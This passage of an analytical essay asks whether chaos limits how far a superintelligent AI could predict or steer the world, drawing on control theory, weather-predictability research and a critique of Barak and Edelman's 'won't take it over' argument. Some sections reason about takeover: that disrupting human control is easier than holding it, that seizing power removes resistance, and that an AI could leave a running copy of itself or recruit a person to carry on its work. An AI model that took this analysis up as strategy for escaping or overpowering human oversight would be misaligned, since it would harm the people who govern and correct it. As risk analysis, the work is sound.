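An agent's pushes must be able to affect every unstable direction, directly or through other variables. Control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of pushes, however large, could take it from any state to any other.

Take two quantities, x and y, that both double at each step, and an agent whose push always moves both by the same amount:

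next x = 2x + u

next y = 2y + u

If we subtract one line from the other, u disappears, so the difference between x and y doubles at each step whatever the agent does. No amount of intelligence or force will bring both to zero unless they start out equal.

If y grows by a factor of 2.1 instead, the system becomes controllable. Starting from x = 1 and y = −1, a push of 84.1 followed by one of −172.2 brings both to zero. With a separate lever for each variable, this would take one step and a force of about 2 on each lever. A small share can therefore make control harder, because a few levers may be enough in principle but still require far more force than the agent has.

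*The other butterfly effect* argues that chaotic systems are sensitive to particular things in particular circumstances and may hardly respond to anything else, so a raging bull may have little more lasting effect than a butterfly. The essay expresses doubt that people can find the right spot to intervene as easily as they imagine. As a reader complained, it gives no evidence of how common such resistance is, but the mathematics shows how it can arise.

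Grigoriev, Cross and Schuster, in *Pinning Control of Spatiotemporal Chaos* (1997), asked how few control points could control a larger chaotic system. They used a ring of logistic maps, each influenced by its two neighbours, and tried to keep every map at the same steady value. One control point is never enough, because the ring looks the same in a mirror and so its disturbances come in pairs that grow at equal rates, much like x and y above. Two control points are enough for a ring of any length, if they are suitably placed and there is no noise. With the wrong spacing, some waves have their still points where the controllers are, so the controllers can't affect them.

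In this idealised ring, an arbitrarily small share of the sites can control all the others. Noise limits how many sites each control point can manage, because a correction fades as it passes from site to site while noise at the far side of the ring keeps growing. With noise of one part in a hundred trillion and strongly chaotic sites, Grigoriev and colleagues estimate that two control points can manage about 40 sites. By their formula, noise of one part in a million reduces this to about 17. For larger rings, they divide the sites into blocks, each with its own pair of control points. In one simulation, they held a ring of 128 sites steady with 32 control points, a quarter of the total.

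Egolf and Socolar (1997), in *Failure of linear control in noisy coupled map lattices*, examined why control fails. They found that the controllers don't run out of strength. A disturbance far from any control point grows for a while before the correction reaches it, and the controllers' own reactions amplify the noise as well. Once the amplified noise is large enough, the controllers' linear picture of the ring is no longer accurate, and their corrections make matters worse. If G is the factor by which noise grows under control, and m is the setting of each logistic map, control lasts only while the noise is below about

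1/(2mG²)

In a ring of ten sites with m at 3.5 and moderate coupling, G was 412, so the controllers could tolerate noise of about one part in a million. In a ring of 20 sites with m at 3.3, G was about 32,000, and the tolerable noise fell to roughly one part in seven billion. Stronger coupling between neighbours raised G to nearly 700 million. A single map is not chaotic at these settings, but the uniform state of the ring is unstable.

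The 20-site ring is the best evidence for the small-share argument. The agent controls a tenth of the sites, sees all of them perfectly and has a good model, yet almost any noise defeats it. Its small share hurts it because its effects take time to reach distant sites. How far this result applies to human affairs depends on how influence travels. In the ring, every effect has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, but a message can reach someone on another continent in a second, and an AI with copies running in many places would have control points throughout the system. An agent may not need to see the whole system either. Grigoriev's *Localized Optimal Control of Spatiotemporal Chaos* describes a scheme with few control points that share limited information with their neighbours.

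### When others push back

Noise doesn't try to defeat anyone, but rivals do. The commenter who pointed out that rivals can use feedback too made an exception for an intruder able to disable them. The toy case gives a rough idea of how such a contest would go. If a rival can push by up to V in ways the agent doesn't foresee, the agent needs

U ≥ a^(d+1) (W + V)

When x doubles at each step and there is no delay or other disturbance, the agent must push twice as hard as the rival to be sure of holding x where it wants. If the two are equally strong, neither can hold x against the other.

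So disrupting someone's control takes less force than exercising it. Suppose people are holding an unstable quantity x steady, x doubles at each step if left alone, and their information is three steps old. A rival with just over a sixteenth of their strength could make them lose control, even if nothing else disturbed the system. Rivalry therefore doesn't always protect the side that currently holds power. An AI would find it hard to impose a detailed order on people who resisted, but it might find it fairly easy to disrupt the order people have now.

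An agent would also be in a much better position if it could stop its rivals from pushing, because V would then drop out of the formula and the agent could manage with less speed and strength. A takeover would stop them, so the thresholds for gaining power and for governing afterwards could be very different. Gaining power might require a short burst of superior speed or force, while the threshold for governing would depend mostly on natural disturbances.

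The same commenter suggested that an intruder that could not keep checking back would have to set off something that repairs itself and keeps steering towards the original goal. For example, an AI might leave a copy of itself running somewhere, or convince a person to carry on the work. Either act would start a new feedback loop. People could break the loop by finding the copy or changing the person's mind, but they would first have to notice it.

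### Why nobody knows the real threshold

To apply this to the world, we would need to know how fast differences grow in the systems that determine who has power, because the threshold is very sensitive to that rate. With a delay of ten steps, a growth factor of 1.5 requires a push 86 times as large as the worst disturbance, while a factor of 2 requires one 2,048 times as large. Nobody can measure growth rates in politics or war well enough to tell these two factors apart, and in many cases it isn't clear that differences grow exponentially at all.

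Errors may not grow at a single rate. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* discusses Lorenz's 1969 argument that certain fluids with motion on many scales have a fixed forecast horizon. Such a horizon arises when small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to grow from a tenth of the tolerable size to the full size, two days to grow from a hundredth to a tenth, and half as long for each smaller tenfold step. Someone who had measured only how fast large errors grow would expect an error of one millionth of the tolerable size to take 24 days to reach full size. It would take less than eight, and no error, however small, would take more than eight. The effects of an agent's tiny push would spread just as fast, but so would those of every tiny disturbance the agent had missed.

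The size of the disturbances is no easier to estimate. The toy case assumes a maximum, but there is no known limit in history. A pandemic or an assassination can cause a far larger disturbance than any in the previous decade's records. An agent that can always push harder may cope with disturbances of unknown size, but one with limited force can only make them less likely to defeat it. Disturbances also depend on what the agent can predict, and a superintelligence might foresee events that surprise everyone else. If so, an estimate based on what surprises humans would set the threshold too high for it, by an unknown amount.

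The choice of target may matter most. An AI that wanted one exact future, down to who holds which office in fifty years, would almost certainly fail because of the limits in this section. An AI that wanted power would probably accept any of an enormous number of futures in which it had power. Kawan's result suggests that the difficulty would depend partly on how strongly events would carry the world out of that set, or into it, if the AI did nothing. If people were already handing more and more decisions to AI systems for their own reasons, an AI that wanted power might need to steer very little.

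## Weather as a test case: forecast limits and simulated control

Meteorologists have spent sixty years measuring how fast small differences grow in the atmosphere, which nobody can do for politics. They have also estimated how far ahead the best possible forecaster could predict, and some have simulated controllers that steer weather with small pushes. If chaos seriously limits what a superintelligence could predict or control, the limits should show up in weather.

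### Why better instruments may not help for long

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good their instruments. Logarithmic returns on measurement alone would not impose such a limit. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains many small eddies. Errors in the whole system double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Errors at each scale also spread to the next larger one.

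Each finer scale therefore adds less time to a forecast than the one before. Physics Today applies this to a computer model that divides the air into boxes and, given perfect observations, can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. If errors double twice as fast each time the boxes halve in size, even infinitely small boxes give a forecast of only

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

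The factor of one half is only for illustration. The true factor depends on how the wind's energy divides between large and small motions. For motions smaller than about 400 kilometres, energy falls off roughly as the 5/3 power of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance). *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives the scaling for this case, in which each halving of scale multiplies the time it adds by 2^(-2/3), or 0.63. If the largest scale contributes a time T, the total is

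T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7T

For larger motions, energy falls off as the third power instead. Errors then grow at about the same rate at every scale, and if this were also true of the smallest motions, the sum would have no limit. The argument for a fixed horizon therefore depends on the small motions.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* points out that Lorenz's 1969 model combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 law, which does not apply to such a flow. The paper repeats the calculation with consistent equations and finds no fixed forecast horizon for two-dimensional flow, but it does find one for a different simplified flow that follows the 5/3 law. Lorenz's conclusion therefore still stands, although his original model was a poor basis for it. As of 2024, nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid motion have a fixed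 horizon.

Lorenz later explained that errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they have produced larger-scale errors of roughly one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days, just as initial errors of that size would. At that rate, the wind error would be 16 metres per second by day 13, the difference between calm air and a near gale. Growth slows as errors become large, so Lorenz put the limit of forecasting at a few weeks.

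### Where the limit seems to lie

Small differences also grow rapidly at first in modern simulations. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a German physics-based weather model, five times on a grid fine enough to simulate individual storms. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's weather data. Within 12 hours, the energy in the differences between the runs had grown about 100,000-fold. Energy depends on the square of wind speed, so the differences in wind had grown about 300-fold and were already a third as large as the errors that forecasts start with today. After two days, growth settled at one doubling of energy per day.

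As a rough estimate, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by 20 days if the energy of an error doubled once a day from the start. Errors in ICON grow faster early on, so the gain there is only about four days.

The differences first grow mostly in areas of heavy rain, where condensing water vapour releases heat. Waves in the air and outflow from the tops of storms then spread them, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. Selz and Craig also varied the starting error in coarser versions of ICON. Reducing it lengthened the forecast horizon steadily until the error was about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as useless once the energy of its error reached a quarter of the maximum, so someone who could tolerate larger errors would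 get a longer horizon.

Forecast limits vary with the definition used and the kind of weather. Several of the estimates below come from a summary in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). The hurricane figure comes from *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (2021), which cautions that errors in real forecasts have several causes and don't establish an intrinsic limit.

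| What people forecast | Estimated horizon | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cumulus clouds | About 1 hour | Lorenz's 1969 model |
| Hurricane intensity | 4–5 days | When errors in real forecasts level off |
| Winds worldwide at about 9 km altitude | 12–13 days | ICON, with almost perfect starting data |
| Mid-latitude weather | About 15 days | Starting errors a tenth of today's |
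| Mid-latitude weather | 17 days | When nearly identical simulations have fully diverged |
| Tropical weather | Over 20 days | When nearly identical simulations have fully diverged |
| The average of many forecasts | About 23 days | Averaging cancels some of the random errors |

The two-week figure for the forecast limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Modern estimates from much better models mostly fall within about a week of the two-week figure, so it has held up well. But all these estimates come from models, and no one can test them by rerunning the real atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions.

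The horizon also varies from day to day. Forecasters estimate it by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how quickly they diverge. Relief agencies use the same forecasts to decide when a flood or storm is likely enough to justify sending food and medicine in advance. An agent that could wait for predictable conditions before acting would do better than the average horizon suggests.

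It is also unclear how much butterflies matter in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that an error's initial magnitude matters much more than its spatial scale. Because large weather systems contain so much energy, a tiny percentage error in measuring one can harm a forecast as much as getting a small eddy completely wrong. They concluded that large-scale errors often limit forecasts and would swamp any effect of butterflies. Forecasters can therefore still improve by measuring large patterns better, but anyone hoping to steer a storm with one small, well-chosen disturbance would first have to know those patterns with extraordinary precision.

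### Forecasts from neural networks

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well just by learning from past records. One estimate held that a forecaster would need 10^30 years of data to find a past day that closely matched the present one. Neural networks now forecast well with about 40 years of data, and on many common measures they beat the best physics-based models. Like Guinn's chess results, the estimate showed the limits of one method, in this case searching for near-identical days. The networks can instead learn from similar events in other parts of the world.

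These networks still lose most of their skill after about ten days when they start from ordinary weather data. Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting data could make forecasts useful for longer. They ran GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, from the best available reconstruction of the weather on a given date. They then compared the forecast with the weather that actually followed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the period that the forecast had to match.

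For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also fitted 61 cases to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill until day 33. They conclude that some starting states allow forecasts far beyond two weeks, and suggest that rapid growth in small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

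Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that came afterwards. The method resembles control as much as prediction. GraphCast is chaotic, so small changes to its starting state can lead to very different simulated weather, and Vonich and Hakim searched for the changes that would keep the simulation close to the real weather. To fit more than 14 days, they had to switch to more precise arithmetic. The adjustments were becoming too small for ordinary computer numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, far more than any weather instrument can measure.

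Vonich and Hakim also tried 732 of their improved starting states in a second network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of this gap comes from differences between the networks' designs. For example, GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the weather six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one. But, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, part of the improvement must have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults rather than from describing the atmosphere better. Their strongest reply to sceptics is that the two starting snapshots contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they had to match, which leaves limited room for a match by chance. To settle the question, someone would have to find such a starting state using only observations made before the forecast begins.

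### Do the networks contain the butterfly effect?

A network that leaves out the fast growth of small errors would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six networks with the same tiny differences they had used in ICON. Some, including Pangu-Weather, showed no rapid early growth. If those results were right, forecasts could extend indefinitely as measurements improved. Others, including GraphCast, showed rapid growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise spread evenly over the map, not from storms. In two networks, this growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) covers four newer networks that forecast probabilities. Errors in these networks spread from small scales to large ones, but the rapid early growth is still too weak.

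Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found a likely reason why some neural-network weather models have no butterfly effect. The networks learn from data that leave out small, fast motions, typically snapshots taken 6 to 24 hours apart, so they learn the average effect of those motions without the errors the motions would introduce. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, each with a different time step. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When the 1-hour version ran continuously, something like the butterfly effect appeared, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

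The same trade-off appeared in a simple model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network given everything. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in the first network's forecasts than in the model itself. Networks of this kind can also run the weather backwards with some skill, by 6.5 days in one test. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because the processes that smooth out small differences going forwards amplify them very rapidly in reverse.

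This weakens Vonich and Hakim's case for a longer natural limit, because the network they used doesn't reproduce the process thought to set the limit. They could answer that physics-based models may exaggerate that process, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that a network isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based model. For now, the evidence for a limit of two to three weeks seems stronger. The results also show that a good forecaster can gain a lot by ignoring detail. A superintelligence would probably look for such shortcuts in any chaotic system, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

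### Keeping Lorenz's model on one wing

A plot of Lorenz's 1963 equations looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction the fluid can turn. Miyoshi and Sun built a feedback loop that kept the fluid on one wing. Every eight time steps, their controller took a noisy measurement and combined it with its earlier forecasts to estimate the current state. It then ran three new forecasts up to 301 steps ahead, or about four turns around a wing. If any of them switched wings, the controller compared one that switched with one that didn't and used the difference to set the direction of its pushes.

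Miyoshi and Sun tested 378 combinations of forecast length, push size and choice of variables, running each 40 times for 8,000 steps. A run succeeded only if the fluid stayed on one wing throughout, for more than 100 turns. With forecasts of four turns, the controller did well using pushes of just over 0.04 on a single variable, about 3% of the typical measurement error.

That comparison understates the strength of the pushes. The controller could push at seven of every eight steps, and under control the fluid's state moved by only about 0.5 per step, so pushes of 0.05 were a tenth as large as the fluid's own movement. This is still a small force, but it is far larger relative to the fluid than a butterfly's wingbeat is relative to a tornado.

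Pushes of the same size in random directions didn't work, since they were as likely to help the fluid switch as to prevent it. A switch took about 2.3 turns to develop, and control nearly always failed when the forecasts covered less than 2.5. The controller only needed to forecast far enough ahead to detect a switch while a small push could still prevent it. Errors in this model grow about fifteenfold in four turns, so the controller's typical error of 0.32 in estimating the state would grow to about 5. The centres of the two wings are 24 apart, so a four-turn forecast was still usually accurate enough to distinguish them.

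Control tended to get worse once the pushes were about as large as the fluid's own movement in one step. At that size, pushes made after false alarms also began to do harm, whereas small ones were harmless.

### Preventing extremes with one push at a time

Three variables are very few, so researchers moved on to a model that Lorenz published in 1996. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude, and each changes according to

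dX_j/dt = (X_(j+1) − X_(j−2)) X_(j−1) − X_j + 8

The first term carries disturbances around the ring, the second damps them, and the constant 8 supplies energy. If one unit of time represents five days, errors double about every two days, much as they do in weather models. About twice a year, some variable rises above 14.2, which researchers treat as an extreme event.

An earlier method, by Sun, Miyoshi and a colleague, prevented extreme events by pushing on all 40 sites. Its success rate fell to about 60% when it could push on only one site, in the setting that Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025) used for comparison in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*. Their own controller receives noisy measurements every six hours and makes ten forecasts of the next week. If any of them contains an extreme event, it simulates a push at each of the 40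 sites, which takes 400 forecasts, and chooses the site where the worst outcome is least bad. It updates the choice once a day and stops pushing when the danger has passed.

Over 1,000 simulated years, the controller prevented 94% of extreme events when it pushed at one site at a time, and 99.4% when it could push at two of the 11 sites nearest the predicted event. Without control, there would be about 200 extreme events per century. The earlier method would leave about 80, the one-site version about 12, and the two-site version about one.

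Much of the improvement came from stronger pushes. Mitsui and colleagues used up to three times as much energy as the earlier method, and when they used the same amount, they prevented only 45% of events. Preventing 94% of events took a push of 1.6, which is a fifth of the constant energy supply at one site but only 0.5% of the supply to the whole ring.

This result suggests that acting on a small share of a chaotic system can sometimes be enough to steer it. In the rings of logistic maps where control failed, the control points were fixed in place and the aim was to hold every site at an exact value. Mitsui and colleagues' controller also acts on a small share of the ring at any moment, but it can choose where to act and only has to prevent one kind of outcome. An AI that could contact anyone, but only a few people at a time, could similarly choose where to act.

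The controller also worked fairly well with missing information. When it could measure only every other site, the one-site version's success rate fell by up to 26%. The two-site version's rate fell by 5 to 10%, or by at most 4% after some retuning. But success in a single case could depend on tiny details. In one example, pushes of 1.21 and 1.22 led to very different peaks because the controller then selected different sites.

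### A simulated cyclone

Testing every possible push would take far too long in a realistic weather model. Yohei Sawada, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, introduced a shortcut using Lorenz's three equations in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) and extended it to the 40-variable ring in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024). Weather services already have a formula for correcting many forecasts at once when a new measurement arrives. Sawada enters the future he wants into this formula as if it had already been measured. Suppose that, among 100 forecasts, the ones with a weaker storm tend to start with drier air in a certain place. The controller can then use the formula to work out that drying the air there should weaken the storm, without needing a theory of how storms work.

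Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, report the first use of this method on a tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model. The simulation covered an area 2,000 kilometres square, divided into eight million boxes. Every hour for three days, the controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. It planned each move using forecasts that looked only one hour ahead. The aim was to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, which would mean a weaker storm.

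Sawada and colleagues ran the experiment six times, restricting the controller to smaller and smaller areas. It weakened the storm in five runs and failed in the most restricted one. Among the successful runs, the storm took longer to weaken when the controller could use only small areas, but it eventually weakened about as much. The most effective place to act was about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air reduced the condensation that powers the ring of tall clouds around the eye.

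The area it needed at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of weakening cyclones by cooling the sea found that it would take about 100,000 square kilometres and concluded that the idea was hopeless. Choosing the right place each hour reduced the area at least a hundredfold.

The physical effort would still be enormous. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep, which amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Condensing that much within an hour would release heat at a rate of about 200 gigawatts, roughly the output of 200 large nuclear reactors, and something would have to carry that heat away. By a common estimate, an average hurricane releases about 600 trillion watts through condensation, 3,000 times as much. Chaos can greatly amplify the effect of an intervention,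 but even this fraction of a hurricane's power is more than anyone can currently apply.

It might be cheaper to stop the water from evaporating. Sawada and colleagues estimate that their intervention corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Thin chemical films have cut evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work under a cyclone or what they would do to marine life. Ships or aircraft would also have to keep moving to wherever the controller wanted to act next. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone can control a real cyclone.

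### Attempts on the real atmosphere

People have tried for decades to change real storms, with little success. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft then measured weaker winds nearby. This encouraged the US government to begin Project STORMFURY, which lasted from 1962 until the early 1980s. The early results looked promising, but later studies did not confirm that seeding had weakened any storm. Hurricanes often weaken and strengthen by themselves, and nobody could know what a seeded storm would have done without seeding.

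Ordinary cloud seeding has the more modest aim of getting more rain or snow out of clouds. Aircraft or ground stations release particles around which droplets or ice crystals can form. Miyoshi and Sun describe its success as limited, mainly because it works only where the air already holds more water than it can keep as vapour. Seeding can't produce a rainstorm from dry air, and its value against dangerous weather is unclear.

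Seeding did not test chaos control as Miyoshi and Sun understand it, however, because the pilots over Hurricane Esther did not have 100 forecasts showing where a push would have the most effect and were not correcting their plan every hour. Their failure shows that a crude push did not reliably work, about as one would expect from the random pushes in Miyoshi and Sun's simulations. A superintelligence could presumably choose its pushes much better, but it would still need fleets of ships or aircraft, or some cheaper way of moving heat and water that nobody has thought of.

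### What the simulations leave out

In all these control experiments, the controller's forecasts used the same equations as the simulated world, so it knew that world's laws perfectly, though not its exact state. Real forecasters don't have this advantage, and Mitsui and colleagues list model error among the things that still need testing. Vonich and Hakim's experiment hints at how much this could matter. They had tuned their small changes to one model of the atmosphere, and about two thirds of the benefit disappeared when they used them in another. Feedback would reduce this loss but might not remove it.

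The simulated controllers also had unusually good information. In the cyclone experiment, the controller received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from about a million points, with temperature accurate to a tenth of a degree and wind to a tenth of a metre per second. No existing network collects data nearly this good inside a real cyclone. An AI could not get such data through intelligence alone, though with enough money it could narrow the gap by paying for better sensors.

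The number of variables is a smaller problem than it seems. The general approach used on models with three and 40 variables, which are far simpler than the atmosphere, also worked on a cyclone model with millions, because the controller targeted only one number, the pressure at the centre. But Sawada and colleagues tested the cyclone controller on only one idealised storm, so nobody knows how often it would succeed.

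Finally, the simulations included no opponent, whereas people would react if they discovered that someone was steering storms towards them. The experiments are therefore a better guide to controlling storms, crops and power grids than to controlling governments, because they show what a controller might do to a complicated system that does not deliberately respond.

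## Forecasting and leadership over long horizons

Leaders of companies and countries make plans that run for years, and other people react to those plans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that superior intelligence brings only a small advantage in this kind of planning. They accepted that AI would overtake people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science.

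They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its merits as soon as it is finished, as with a bridge design or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world, needs a plan that spans years and many people, and nobody can be sure the plan is good until it has been carried out.

1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less extra intelligence improves it, because the world is too unpredictable.
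2. So AI will have its greatest advantage in short-term work.
3. Humans can use AI systems with only short-term goals to do that work for them.
4. So an AI with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over humans aided by short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman are right to compare the AI with humans who have good tools, since those are the humans it would face. But premise 3 assumes that the tools stay on the human side and that people can direct them quickly enough.

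### Error against horizon

Barak and Edelman support the first premise by sketching a curve of forecasting error against horizon. The error rises until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as always forecasting the long-run average. Before that point, good forecasts take more skill and data as the horizon lengthens. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions of moderate difficulty, where effort makes a difference.

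The curve is a sketch without numbers, but a toy example shows what it implies. Suppose errors double every month until they reach the plateau. An ordinary forecaster starts with an error of 10% of the plateau, and a much better one starts with 0.1%.

| Months ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 6.4% |
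| 8 | 100% | 26% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The better forecaster's advantage is gone by month ten, as Barak and Edelman say it must be. But it is very large around months four to six, when one forecaster still knows a great deal and the other knows nothing useful. The curve supports their conclusion only if a bid for power requires forecasts past the second plateau, and nobody has measured where that plateau lies in politics or business.

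### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should raise market share, and the human can check that reasoning. Barak and Edelman think an AI chief executive could do better only by using strategies that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of millions of possible continuations. The firm would have to follow such a strategy on trust for years. They doubt that such strategies work in a chaotic world, or that a board would agree to one.

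The second doubt fits Patel's view that power rests on authority and trust. The first hurts the AI firm less than it seems to. If nobody can plan ten years ahead, neither firm has an advantage in ten-year planning, and the one that does everything else better will win. An AI chief executive could read every report and answer every question within seconds. The human chief executive could become superfluous in the same way as the human in a team with a chess engine. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that such teams used to beat engines playing alone, but that the human presumably no longer adds anything.

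One commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so showing that most would fail isn't enough. Another disputed the classification of jobs, pointing out that Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter.

### Swedish army tests

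Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about human leaders. Sweden tested the cognitive ability of young men when they enlisted for military service, and Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later careers.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
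| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders score only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, around the 80th percentile. Companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

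The pattern is weaker than it sounds. Chief executives of large firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Much of the contrast therefore comes from doctors, and medical schools select students by their grades. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon, so under their theory scores should not rise with firm size.

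Leaders also need qualities other than intelligence. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests and found that chief executives of large companies were in about the top 5% of men on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. A board that wants several qualities will rarely find a candidate who is exceptional at all of them, so it accepts a lower test score in exchange for another strength. Heninger makes this point about charisma in his reply for AI Impacts. This trade-off would produce the Swedish figures even if intelligence were very useful to leaders. An AI might not face the same trade-off, since developers could train one system to be both intelligent and charismatic.

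Barak and Edelman say that the best possible performance takes less skill once the horizon is long enough, because simple rules then do as well as anything. Heninger also responds to this claim, arguing that finding the right rules and knowing when to use them can be very hard. He thinks chaos reduces how much each further increase in intelligence improves the result. A very intelligent planner would then still do better than a human one, but by less than one might expect. He adds that the number of years is a poor measure of difficulty unless it is adjusted for how chaotic the system is.

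### The cost of training for distant goals

Another reason Barak and Edelman expect short-term AI is that long-term AI would be harder to train. In reinforcement learning, an agent may get its reward only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent gets through 100 actions 37% of the time, but through 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. The useful training signal shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows.

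*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) suggests that a longer horizon need not make training so much harder. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to label handwritten digits and varied how far ahead the training took rewards into account, without changing the task. The amount of training needed grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, but the exponent that describes how performance improves with more training and larger models hardly changed. Doubling the horizon would then require about twice as much training, rather than the square of the original amount.

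The digit task has no dead ends, so this doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's calculation, but it does show that the exponential difficulty comes from dead ends rather than from length alone. Developers can often avoid dead ends by rewarding partial progress or restarting from a saved point. These methods work for software and mathematics, but much less well for running a real company, where a ten-year strategy gives one result per decade and nobody can restart the market.

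This part of the essay is the most dated. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it routinely to train language models to reason and write code, and AI agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some work that looked long-term in 2022 has turned out to be a series of short tasks that one system can link together, though a decade of corporate strategy may not divide into short tasks as easily.

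### How far ahead people can forecast

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had forecast political and economic events over nearly two decades. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

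From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence agency. They found that some volunteers were consistently much better than others, and called the best 2% superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Their horizon was five times as long, although both groups had similar brains and much the same news. Superforecasters also worked in teams and put in more effort, so intelligence explains only part of the difference. Even so, ordinary forecasters were clearly far from the limit of what anyone could know.

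Some subjects stay predictable for much longer than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise didn't help even at short range. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 account of AI's future, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows a similar split. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up but that most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't.

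People may be bad at long forecasts partly because they get little practice. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that a forecaster can't learn from many ten-year questions in one career, and may apply habits that suit short ones. For example, expecting things to change slowly works well when forecasting next month but may mislead over a decade. A good record on short questions therefore doesn't guarantee accurate long-term forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending proven forecasting methods to long horizons an open problem.

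### AI forecasters catch up

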